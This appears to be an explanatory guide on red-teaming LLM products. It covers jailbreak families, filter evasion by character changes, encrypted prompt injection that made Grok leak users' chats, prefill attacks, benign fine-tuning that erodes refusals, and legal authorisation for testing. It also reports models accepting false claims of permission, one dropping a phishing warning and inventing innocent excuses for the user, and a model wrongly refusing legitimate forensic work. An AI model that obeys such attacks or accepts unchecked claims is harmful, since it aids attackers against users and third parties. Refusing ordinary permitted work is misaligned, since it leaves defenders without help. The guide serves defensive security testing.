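Outsiders can't repeat Qi and colleagues' comparison on the leading commercial models because providers keep the versions from before refusal training private. They can test only the finished products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), about $278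 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. These tests cover filters and monitoring as well as refusal training, so a product that passes may still have shallow refusals.

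### A filter may read text differently from the model

A content filter is a classifier that scores how likely each text is to be harmful and blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest filters look for listed words or phrases. David C warns against relying on these, because there are endless ways to reword the same instruction. A filter that learns from examples handles rewording better, but it can still fail on text unlike its examples, just as refusal training can.

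Filters also have to use little compute, because they run on every message. Companies therefore tend to use a filter model that is much smaller and less capable than the model it protects. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model itself. If the model can interpret a form of text that the filter can't, the filter will pass a request that the model then answers. Using a more similar model as the filter reduces this gap, but the two may then share weaknesses.

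The filter may also have less context than the model. A reply such as "yes, the second one" could refer to a pair of boots or to something dangerous, and a filter that receives only the reply can't tell which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports this weakness in the company's earlier filters, which checked inputs and outputs separately. Some outputs were impossible to interpret without the matching input.

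Anthropic then tried a filter that receives the whole exchange. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query as they had with the old filter, but there were only 13 such findings against the old filter and two against the new one. The two filters also protected different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference.

Text that confuses a filter often makes the model less accurate too. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method of getting past filters and to 32.3% with another. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive a poor answer. However, the difference between the two methods suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

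*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases an input filter can't work if it runs much faster than the model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. If a harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that looks like an ordinary message, a model with enough computing time can open it and follow the request, but the faster filter can't open it or distinguish it from a harmless message.

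The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, and it concerns a model that the researchers designed to open them, which they admit is contrived. The result shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but not how often filters fail on real ones. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid the problem, but it would take as much compute to run and would itself need protection. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model. Anthropic's newer filters partly address this by also using the model's internal activity.

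### Stricter filters block more harmless messages

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary messages. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary messages produces many mistakes.

Suppose a large retailer's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, it catches 95 attacks, misses five, and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Fewer than one in 100 of its 10,094 daily alarms is a real attack.

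A stricter filter might catch 99 attacks and wrongly flag 3% of harmless messages. Each day, it would stop four more attacks than the current filter but block almost 20,000 more harmless messages.

Security researchers had already met this problem in intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector caught all of those records and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring them.

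A content filter often blocks a message automatically instead of alerting an employee, so its mistakes affect customers directly. The shoe shop might lose sales as a result, and its managers might loosen the filter or turn it off.

Better filters can make far fewer mistakes. Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the new one flagged 0.05%. The table applies these figures to the retailer's messages as false alarm rates, assuming the filter still catches 95 of the 100 attacks.

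| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about five out of six alarms would be false. Anthropic designed these filters for a narrow range of topics, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A shop that wants to block rudeness, competitors' names and requests for discounts would probably have more difficulty, because ordinary customers mention these things often.

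The results also depend on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the retailer's million messages were malicious, the original filter would catch 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be real. In a penetration test, nearly all the messages may be malicious. Testers can then learn which attacks the filter missed, but very little about how many customers a stricter filter would block.

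Refusal training can involve the same trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on jailbreaks and on harmless questions that sound dangerous. When they trained Google's Gemma-2 to prefer good replies over bad ones, only 3.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, but the model refused 31.6% of the harmless questions. When they trained it on examples of reasoning, it refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but 38.6% of jailbreaks succeeded. The two methods also used different mixes of training data, which may explain part of the difference.

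Some models did badly on both measures. After plain training on example replies, Llama-3.1 refused 59.6% of the harmless questions and still complied with 47.8% of the jailbreaks.

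## What kinds of bypass do testers try?

Published bypasses fall into six broad families. Testers often mix them in one conversation, but the families stress different guardrails, so a product can resist one and fail badly against another.

| Family | What the tester does | Guardrail under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| False context | Gives an untrue reason, role or permission for a request | Refusal training, system prompt |
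| Gradual escalation | Reaches the goal through a series of smaller requests | Refusal training, filters that check one message at a time |
| Disguised text | Writes a request in a form that the model can interpret and the filter misreads | Input filter |
| Planted instructions | Puts instructions in a page or file that the model will read | System prompt, tool permissions |
| Interface misuse | Uses a developer feature to write part of the model's own reply | Refusal training |
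| Automated search | Has software generate and refine many attempts | Filters, limits on accounts |

### False context

A false context makes a forbidden request look like an allowed one. The user might set the request in a story, ask the model to play a character who would answer it, or claim a job or permission that would make it legitimate. Such claims are hard to handle with refusal training because some are true and the model usually can't check them. If a customer tells the shoe shop's chatbot that the manager has approved her discount, the model has no evidence except her message.

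Criminals and spies use false contexts too. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had posed as security researchers, or as students in capture-the-flag contests (hacking competitions), to get help that its Gemini model would otherwise have refused. One attacker asked about weaknesses in a compromised system, was refused, then described the task as a contest exercise and got a useful answer. According to Google, the attacker kept using this excuse for several weeks.

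Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes a larger case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The group pretended to work for legitimate security-testing firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking and security company Cisco, measured how often a false context works, which case histories like these can't show. Across 15 commercial models, role-play attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time, the highest rate among the five conversational strategies compared.

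Providers have begun to check some user claims instead of relying on the model to judge them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a scheme for security professionals in which users who verify their identity get fewer refusals on security work. The scheme started in February 2026 and was expanding in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could also apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work.

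Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three levels of access. Applicants identify themselves, describe their work and attest to their security controls. Individuals can get only the lowest level. The programme normally requires Anthropic to retain users' data to check for misuse.

A provider could instead train its models to doubt everyone, but this would hinder defenders. *The story behind the intelligence*, from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, calls this the "safety penalty". Its example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026.

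Even a tester whose identity has been verified may lack permission to attack a particular system, and the provider often can't tell. The shoe shop has an easier problem because it can check its own records to see whether the manager approved a discount. If the model has to judge a claim without such records, a false claim will probably work at least some of the time.

### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, a tester starts with a harmless request and works towards the forbidden one, with each message going a little further than the last reply. No single message has to look bad. This is hard for refusal training to handle, and it can get past a filter that checks each message separately.

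Conley and Chang's May 2026 study compared single messages with longer conversations. Each of the 15 models received 2,006 single messages. Another 1,456 conversations, containing 6,986 attacks in total, let the attacker adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, single messages succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, and attacks in conversation succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time.

| Model | Success, single message | Success, conversation |
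|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages, but failed more than twice as often in conversation. The two Grok rows show the same model with and without a setting that makes it work through a problem before answering. Turning that setting on halved the attack success rate in conversation.

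More turns did not always help the attacker. All three of Amazon's Nova models in the study resisted attacks much better in conversation than on single messages. But the two halves of the study used different attacks, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the gap. Some models may have been weak against the particular methods in the single-message set.

The figures for conversation also include strategies other than gradual escalation, such as adopting a role or rephrasing a request after a refusal. Gradual escalation itself was the least successful of the five strategies, at 20.0%. The study is therefore good evidence that testers should hold conversations, but weaker evidence that they should escalate gradually.

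Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Average success differed by only about 10 percentage points between the best and worst strategies, but by 80 to 89 points between the most and least resistant models within each strategy. If role play fails against one client's chatbot, that therefore tells a tester little about whether it will work against another client's chatbot that uses a different model.

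Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, so a product might resist more of these attacks. Cisco also sells protection for AI systems. An earlier Cisco study, covered in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attacks in conversation succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time. That range overlaps heavily with the one for closed models, so choosing a closed model does not by itself ensure more resistance.

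Providers can respond by filtering the exchange as a whole, as Anthropic does with its newer classifiers. This helps when the whole attack takes place in one conversation, but it may not help if the user starts a new one for each step.

### Disguised text

Disguised text exploits the gap between what a filter can interpret and what the model behind it can.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, measured how much disguising an attack helps it get past a filter. The researchers work at Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI. They tested six filters: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, two versions of a detector from Protect AI, Nvidia's NeMo Guard and a detector from Vijil. Each filter checked messages before they reached GPT-4o-mini.

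The researchers took 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from public collections and altered them in two ways. Twelve methods changed the characters but left the wording mostly intact. Eight published algorithms substituted similar words or added small spelling mistakes, starting with the words that most influenced the filter. An attempt succeeded if the filter classed the altered message as harmless.

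The table gives the share of prompt injections that each filter missed, averaged over the methods in each group. The first column, from the paper's appendix, is the share it missed before any alteration.

| Filter | Missed, unaltered | Missed, characters changed | Missed, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
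| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |

Changing characters made the clearest difference for Meta's and Vijil's filters, which caught nearly every unaltered injection but missed most of the altered ones. Azure Prompt Shield missed 72.0% of the altered injections, but it also missed 41.1% of the unaltered ones, so the character changes added about 31 percentage points.

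One of the twelve methods of changing characters succeeded every time against all six filters, which raises the average success rate against the second version of Protect AI's detector. The other eleven averaged about 13% against that detector, slightly less than the 15.9% of unaltered injections it missed. Most of these disguises therefore gained the attacker nothing, and they may even have made the messages easier to detect.

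The filters did better on unaltered jailbreaks, but character changes still worked. Azure Prompt Shield missed 10.3% of the originals and 60.2% of those with changed characters. Changing words instead raised its miss rate only to 13.0%, or about two more jailbreaks out of 78. Hackett and colleagues suggest that changing a few words makes little difference because jailbreaks are long. NeMo Guard, which they tested only on jailbreaks, missed 72.5% after character changes and 65.2% after word changes.

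These rates measure only how often messages get past a filter. For a bypass to succeed, the model behind the filter must also interpret the altered message and comply. Hackett and colleagues checked whether their altered messages still worked, but acknowledged that this needed more rigorous measurement. A penetration tester who gets a disguised message through should also record how the product responded. If it replied with nonsense or a refusal, the filter has a flaw but the product's other guardrails held.

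The researchers began telling the filters' makers about these weaknesses in February 2024 and finished in April 2025. The second version of Protect AI's filter, released in April 2024, resisted character changes much better than the first, but the paper doesn't establish that the disclosure caused the improvement. Anthropic's newer filters reduce the mismatch by using the model's internal activity, which reflects how the model has interpreted the text.

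### Instructions in web pages, documents and images

The hidden instructions in an indirect prompt injection can be in a CV, as in David C's example, but also in a web page, an email, or a picture if the model accepts images. A filter that checks only what the user types will miss them.

A demonstration from August 2026 combined planted instructions with disguise. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, put encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked the chatbot Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them, and the user's chats and other personal information went to an address the attacker controlled.

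Guardrails typically scan text in the form it arrives in, and an encrypted instruction is meaningless in that form. Townsend (2026) explains in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that the instructions become readable only inside an environment the system trusts. By then, the guardrail has already checked the text. Testers of products that can run code or convert files therefore need to examine the tools' output as well as input from users and websites.

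Utevsky also used the method to get past safety rules in Google's Gemini. The published accounts give no success rate for either model, so the demonstration proves that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but SC Media reported on 20 August that the chatbot was still leaking data.

### Misuse of the programming interface

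Some interfaces let developers write the first words of a language model's reply, a feature called prefill. It has ordinary uses, such as making the model answer in a particular format. An attacker can use it to begin the reply with agreement to a forbidden request. The model may then continue the reply and comply, because refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens.

Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested prewritten openings in 2026 and published results for ten models. The test included 420 attempts per model, which used 14 variations of the method to seek either malicious code or the system prompt. Seven models accepted the prewritten openings, and the method worked at least twice on each of them. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was 4.7% across all seven. Most of the successful attempts also used a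 false context, in which earlier messages made it look as though the model had already agreed to help.

The other three models scored 0% because the interface rejected the input before it reached them, so a buyer can't use those scores to judge the models themselves. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Bedrock service. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, whose 2026 paper named the technique, reached 77% against the same model in a separate test without that protection.

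A company can gain or lose the guardrail against prewritten openings to a model's reply by changing its host. OpenAI's own interface rejects these openings, but Microsoft's Azure accepted them when Do used it to reach GPT-4o, and Do succeeded in 1.4% of attempts. Common software for running open-weight models also accepts them unless an administrator adds a check.

Providers can close this route completely by rejecting any request that ends with a message in the model's name. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock do so. Anthropic removed the option to send such requests with its Claude 4.6 models, although developers had found it useful and Anthropic had once recommended it. An OpenAI engineer wrote that OpenAI had never offered the option because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

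Trend Micro sells a scanner that includes this test, and the models in it are now old. The check is quick, though, and the result depends as much on how the client hosts the model as on the model itself. It matters most for clients whose customers or staff can send requests directly to the interface, since someone typing into the shoe shop's chat window normally can't write the chatbot's side of the conversation.

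### Automated search

In automated search, one model attempts a bypass, the target replies, and the attacking model uses the reply to improve its next attempt. Conley and Chang cite GALA, an attacking agent that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns against the models its developers sampled.

Search works best when the target gives detailed feedback. Hackett and colleagues could download five of the six filters they tested, and those five return a confidence score with each decision. An attacker can use the score to see whether a small change helped, even if the filter still blocks the message. Azure Prompt Shield returns only the decision, so the attacker has to work by trial and error.

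Researchers used one filter's scores to attack another. They ranked the words in each message by how much they influenced the second version of Protect AI's detector, altered the high-ranking words, and sent the result to Azure Prompt Shield. This improved seven of the eight attack algorithms on prompt injections and six on jailbreaks.

But the gains were small. On prompt injections, the best algorithm's success rate rose from 70.0% to 73.1%. The largest improvement on jailbreaks was from 11.5% to 15.4% (from 9 to 12 of 78 jailbreaks), which the paper reports as a 33% improvement. Hiding the confidence score still made the search less efficient, but a determined attacker could make up for a little of the loss.

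Hackett and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could send unlimited queries. Real services can cap queries and ban accounts that send hundreds of near-identical messages. A penetration test may not test these limits, because clients often lift them so that the testers can work quickly. Whether an attacker can adapt a search to a particular defence is a separate question, and it affects how far any low success rate can be trusted.

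### What real attackers do

Most of the evidence above comes from people whose job is to find new bypasses. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes attackers instead. Talos collected prompt logs and other files that hackers left behind while using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers wanted help with their own operations, such as writing malware, running scams and finding vulnerabilities.

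Talos found that attackers in this material usually claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Claims to own the target were among the most common. Attackers also described their work as a contest or part of a bug bounty, much as Google had reported nine months earlier. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in any of the material.

Some of them used false context that a single test message would not reveal. One saved a claim of permission in the tool's memory, which then applied to every later session. Others split a risky job across several sessions and files. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents, gave none of them the full objective, and worded the instructions neutrally. Talos found little or no sign that guardrails had interfered with the toolkit.

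The models sometimes refused, but often too late or inconsistently. One attacker said he was testing the defences of his home network and got a model to build a tool for flooding targets with traffic. He already had a working tool when the model began to object, after the conversation suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

In another log, a model warned that a bulk email campaign was "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the recipients were former users of his site, and the model reversed its judgement without checking. The names of the address lists suggested that the lists came from other companies, but the model invented an innocent explanation for the names.

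One model refused to test a company's systems unless the user supplied a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope. Talos also saw a model refuse to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations short claims of ownership were enough to start password attacks.

A refusal did not always stop an attacker. One attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a commercial model, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Better guardrails on the commercial model would not have prevented that.

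The logs are a biased sample. Talos found them because the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). People who make such mistakes may be less likely to use advanced bypasses, or to need a disguise beyond a lie. Talos gives no count for each technique, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a percentage.

Talos could not always tell which claims were false either. Some of the people who mentioned a bug bounty were probably telling the truth, including one whose files listed the programme's payments and permitted targets. A model that helped them was doing what its provider intended. Nick Biasini, a technical leader at Talos, told Axios that models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional researchers and testers.

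### Plain and exotic methods in a test plan

The Talos logs are a good reason to start a test with plain lies. A false claim takes a minute to type and needs no special knowledge, so far more people could use it than could disguise text or run an automated search. Testers who send mainly encoded messages might find that a product resisted every attack, but not learn what it does when a customer falsely says the manager approved a request. Testers should also continue after a refusal, since several of the attackers in the logs succeeded on a later try.

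Attackers may have avoided exotic methods only because plain claims were enough, so the logs do not show that those methods are not worth trying. If identity checks stop plain claims from working, published disguises would be an easy next step. Hackett and colleagues found that character changes take very little effort.

The logs also concern people asking a public model for help, which differs from attacking a company's product. Someone who plants instructions in a web page usually can't respond to a refusal by trying a better story. The planted text has to get past the filter and influence the model on its own, so disguise matters more to that attacker. Utevsky's attack on Grok is an example.

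The time testers give each family should therefore depend mostly on the product's guardrails. If a chatbot can issue refunds and relies on its system prompt to decide who gets one, false claims and long conversations should take up most of the test. A product that reads strangers' documents needs more testing with planted instructions. If a company relies heavily on a filter it bought, testers should include disguised text even though it was absent from the attackers' logs, because the filter's performance on ordinary wording does not reliably predict its performance on altered text. Meta's filter missed one unaltered injection in about 650 and, on average, seven in ten with changed characters.

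## How does testing a public model differ from testing a company's own application?

Someone who tests a public chat product is testing its provider's guardrails, which only the provider can repair. The guardrails in a company's own application usually have several owners. The owners depend on whether the application calls a provider's model or runs one the company controls.

| | Provider's chat product | Application that calls a provider's model | Application on an open-weight or further-trained model |
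|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the guardrails | The provider | The provider owns the refusal training and some filters; the company owns the system prompt, tools and any filters it adds | The company, including the effects of any training it adds |
| What the tester can see | Replies and published rules | Also the system prompt, logs and tool code, if the client shares them | Also the model's weights and internal activity |
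| Who can repair a fault | The provider | Each owner, for its own part | The company |
| How long a result stays valid | Until the provider changes the model or a filter | Until either of them changes something | Until the company changes something |

Some products fall between the last two columns. A provider may train its model further on a customer's data but keep the weights on its own computers. The tester then can't examine the weights, and the provider's filters may still be running.

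Results for public models go out of date in ways that outsiders can't observe. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that a fault in one of Google's models may disappear and reappear as the company changes its tuning. Closely related models can also respond differently to the same input. Even Google's staff sometimes can't tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred tries.

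An application's developer can often reduce this problem by choosing a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the provider retires it. The provider may still change the filters around the model, so a test report should record the test date as well as the model version.

### What an application inherits and what it adds

The shoe shop's chatbot inherits its model's refusal training, and may inherit the provider's filters too. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the first version of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An application that used the same model without the filters would be much easier to attack.

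A large cloud company may not have tested every model it sells. Microsoft has red-teamed the OpenAI models it hosts and put content filters around them. But it also offers Anthropic's models and many open ones, which it classes as non-Microsoft products and has not evaluated. It tells customers to run their own safety evaluations for both groups. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for any decision, advice or action based on its AI services.

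A bypass is often harmful because of what the application adds to the model. Kroll tested a retailer's refund system that reads a photograph of a receipt, looks for the purchase and pays automatically if everything matches. The testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the system approved a refund request that it should have referred to an employee. No test of the public model could have found this, because the refund process existed only in the client's product.

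Kroll also tested an online pharmacy's chatbot, which uses a database of drug fact sheets to answer questions. The testers got past its content filter and made it give inaccurate information about medicines. General refusal training is unlikely to prevent that, since there is no reason to refuse a question about a common drug. Kroll doesn't say how often it finds faults like these, so they are only examples.

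Another of Kroll's clients, a retailer, had hired an outside developer to build a chatbot that links to its customer records. The model's provider, the developer and the retailer share responsibility for that product. The retailer can ask for a fix to the system prompt, but the developer may have to make it, and neither can change the model's refusal training. A finding is therefore more useful if the tester identifies who can act on it.

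### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. In 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless. A company might therefore unknowingly weaken the guardrails that came with the model.

Later researchers asked which harmless examples cause the damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues selected ordinary examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity, and that training on them reduced safety. Eiras and colleagues found in 2025 that the style of the data also matters.

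The largest of these tests is reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers made 138 versions of eight open-weight models by training them further on five public datasets. Three datasets contained general or programming instructions with answers, and the other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions. The researchers then sent each version 288 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attempt at a bypass.

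The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Most versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the results for the 15 LoRA versions of each model.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Range after training | Versions that rose by 10 points or more |
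|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–59.0% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–33.7% | 9 of 15 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–91.7% | 9 of 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 1.7–23.6% | 4 of 15 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3–47.6% | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 0.7–35.8% | 7 of 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 of 15 |

The original Llama model answered two of the 288 requests, and its worst version, trained on only 1,600 examples, answered 170. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, weakened refusals more. The researchers applied it to two of the models with the instruction datasets, and all 18 resulting versions refused much less often, answering 41% to 84% of the harmful requests.

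The general instructions and the programming examples caused nearly all the weakening of refusal. One possible reason is that the examples show the model complying, with few if any refusals. But maths problems contain no refusals either, and in this study they weakened refusal in only one model, OLMo-2-13B.

A company still can't assume that a narrow dataset is safe to train on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on the same maths problems made models substantially less safe, including Llama-3.1-8B, which Cao and colleagues found unaffected. Different training settings may explain the disagreement. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a method for preventing this loss of safety, so its researchers had some interest in finding the loss.

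When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, the share of harmful requests the model answered varied by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the company trained both on the same examples.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained probes to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the same probes to the further-trained versions. For each version they calculated d′, the difference between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

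At the last token of the user's request, every version kept at least 97% of the original separation, including the version of Ministral that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last token before the reply, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. These models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but they refused less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals, and that this is why refusals can be recovered.

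*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that accept speech. The finding is relevant to companies that build telephone agents, such as a customer support line that Kroll tested.

Providers that offer fine-tuning can screen a customer's examples for harmful content, but screening would not catch this problem, because the examples are harmless. The dependable check is to test the finished model. Running the same requests on the original model shows whether the client's training caused a fault or the fault was already there.

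Even without further training, open-weight models differ widely. Ministral-8B answered almost a quarter of the plain harmful requests, while Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer than one in a hundred. The models tested were all fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. The rate at which a model answers plain requests also doesn't measure how well it resists conversational attacks like Cisco's.

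### Who can authorise a test

The shoe shop can't authorise an attack on its provider's service, even though every message to the chatbot passes through that service. The testers therefore need to read the provider's terms as well as their contract with the shop.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions for approved uses under agreed conditions. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also forbids business customers from bypassing its safety mitigations. It is unclear whether a test counts as "unsolicited" if the shop ordered it but OpenAI did not.

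Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using jailbreaks or prompt injection to bypass guardrails in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It also allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The shop's testers could reasonably argue that the second rule covers attempts to override the shop's own system prompt. But the first rule includes prompt injection and has no exception for a customer's product, so getting Anthropic's written agreement would be safer.

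Google's rules have a similar gap. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans manipulating a model to bypass its safety filters, though the company may make exceptions for scientific or educational work. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Google's terms of service that forbids jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". Yet Google's main reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report them.

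Microsoft is more permissive. Its security testing rules encourage attempts to bypass a system prompt or other AI restrictions, as long as testers stay within their own account or one they have explicit permission to test. Customers no longer need advance approval to test their own resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but Microsoft requires outside testers to have the customer's written authorisation.

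That permission may not be enough if the model comes from someone else. Anthropic's policy also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so a company that uses Claude on Azure must follow two sets of rules. Anthropic can suspend the account of a customer it suspects of breaking its policy, which could take the live chatbot offline if the test uses the same account.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself avoids most of these difficulties, because its test messages don't go to a model provider. If it runs the model on rented computers, it still needs to check the host's rules.

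### Bounty programmes give narrow permission

Providers' bounty programmes usually cover only certain faults. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that excludes ordinary jailbreaks. It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes with strict limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one desktop product and set participants five questions about biological safety. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent, moved its focus to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

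Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. Anthropic gives accepted applicants free access to a version of the model set aside for this testing and the harmful biological questions they should try to get it to answer. They may use that access only for authorised red teaming.

Joining a model provider's testing programme doesn't authorise a tester to use the same methods on a client's chatbot, nor does a contract with the client admit the tester to that programme. Before testing begins, the client and tester should agree how the tester will report any faults they find in the underlying model to the provider.

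### Computer misuse law and safe harbours

Under computer misuse laws, the legality of access generally depends on whether it was authorised. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes unauthorised access an offence. Written permission from the system's owner is therefore a penetration tester's main legal protection.

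These laws apply less clearly to someone who jailbreaks a public chatbot through an ordinary account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people don't break the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The ruling probably makes it harder to prosecute someone only for ignoring a chatbot's rules. Using an injection to get a stranger's address from the shop's order system looks much more like conventional unauthorised access.

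According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy concerns criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. Whether the policy covers research into a model's harmful answers is uncertain, because those answers may not involve a security flaw in the usual sense.

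Researchers have asked AI companies for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

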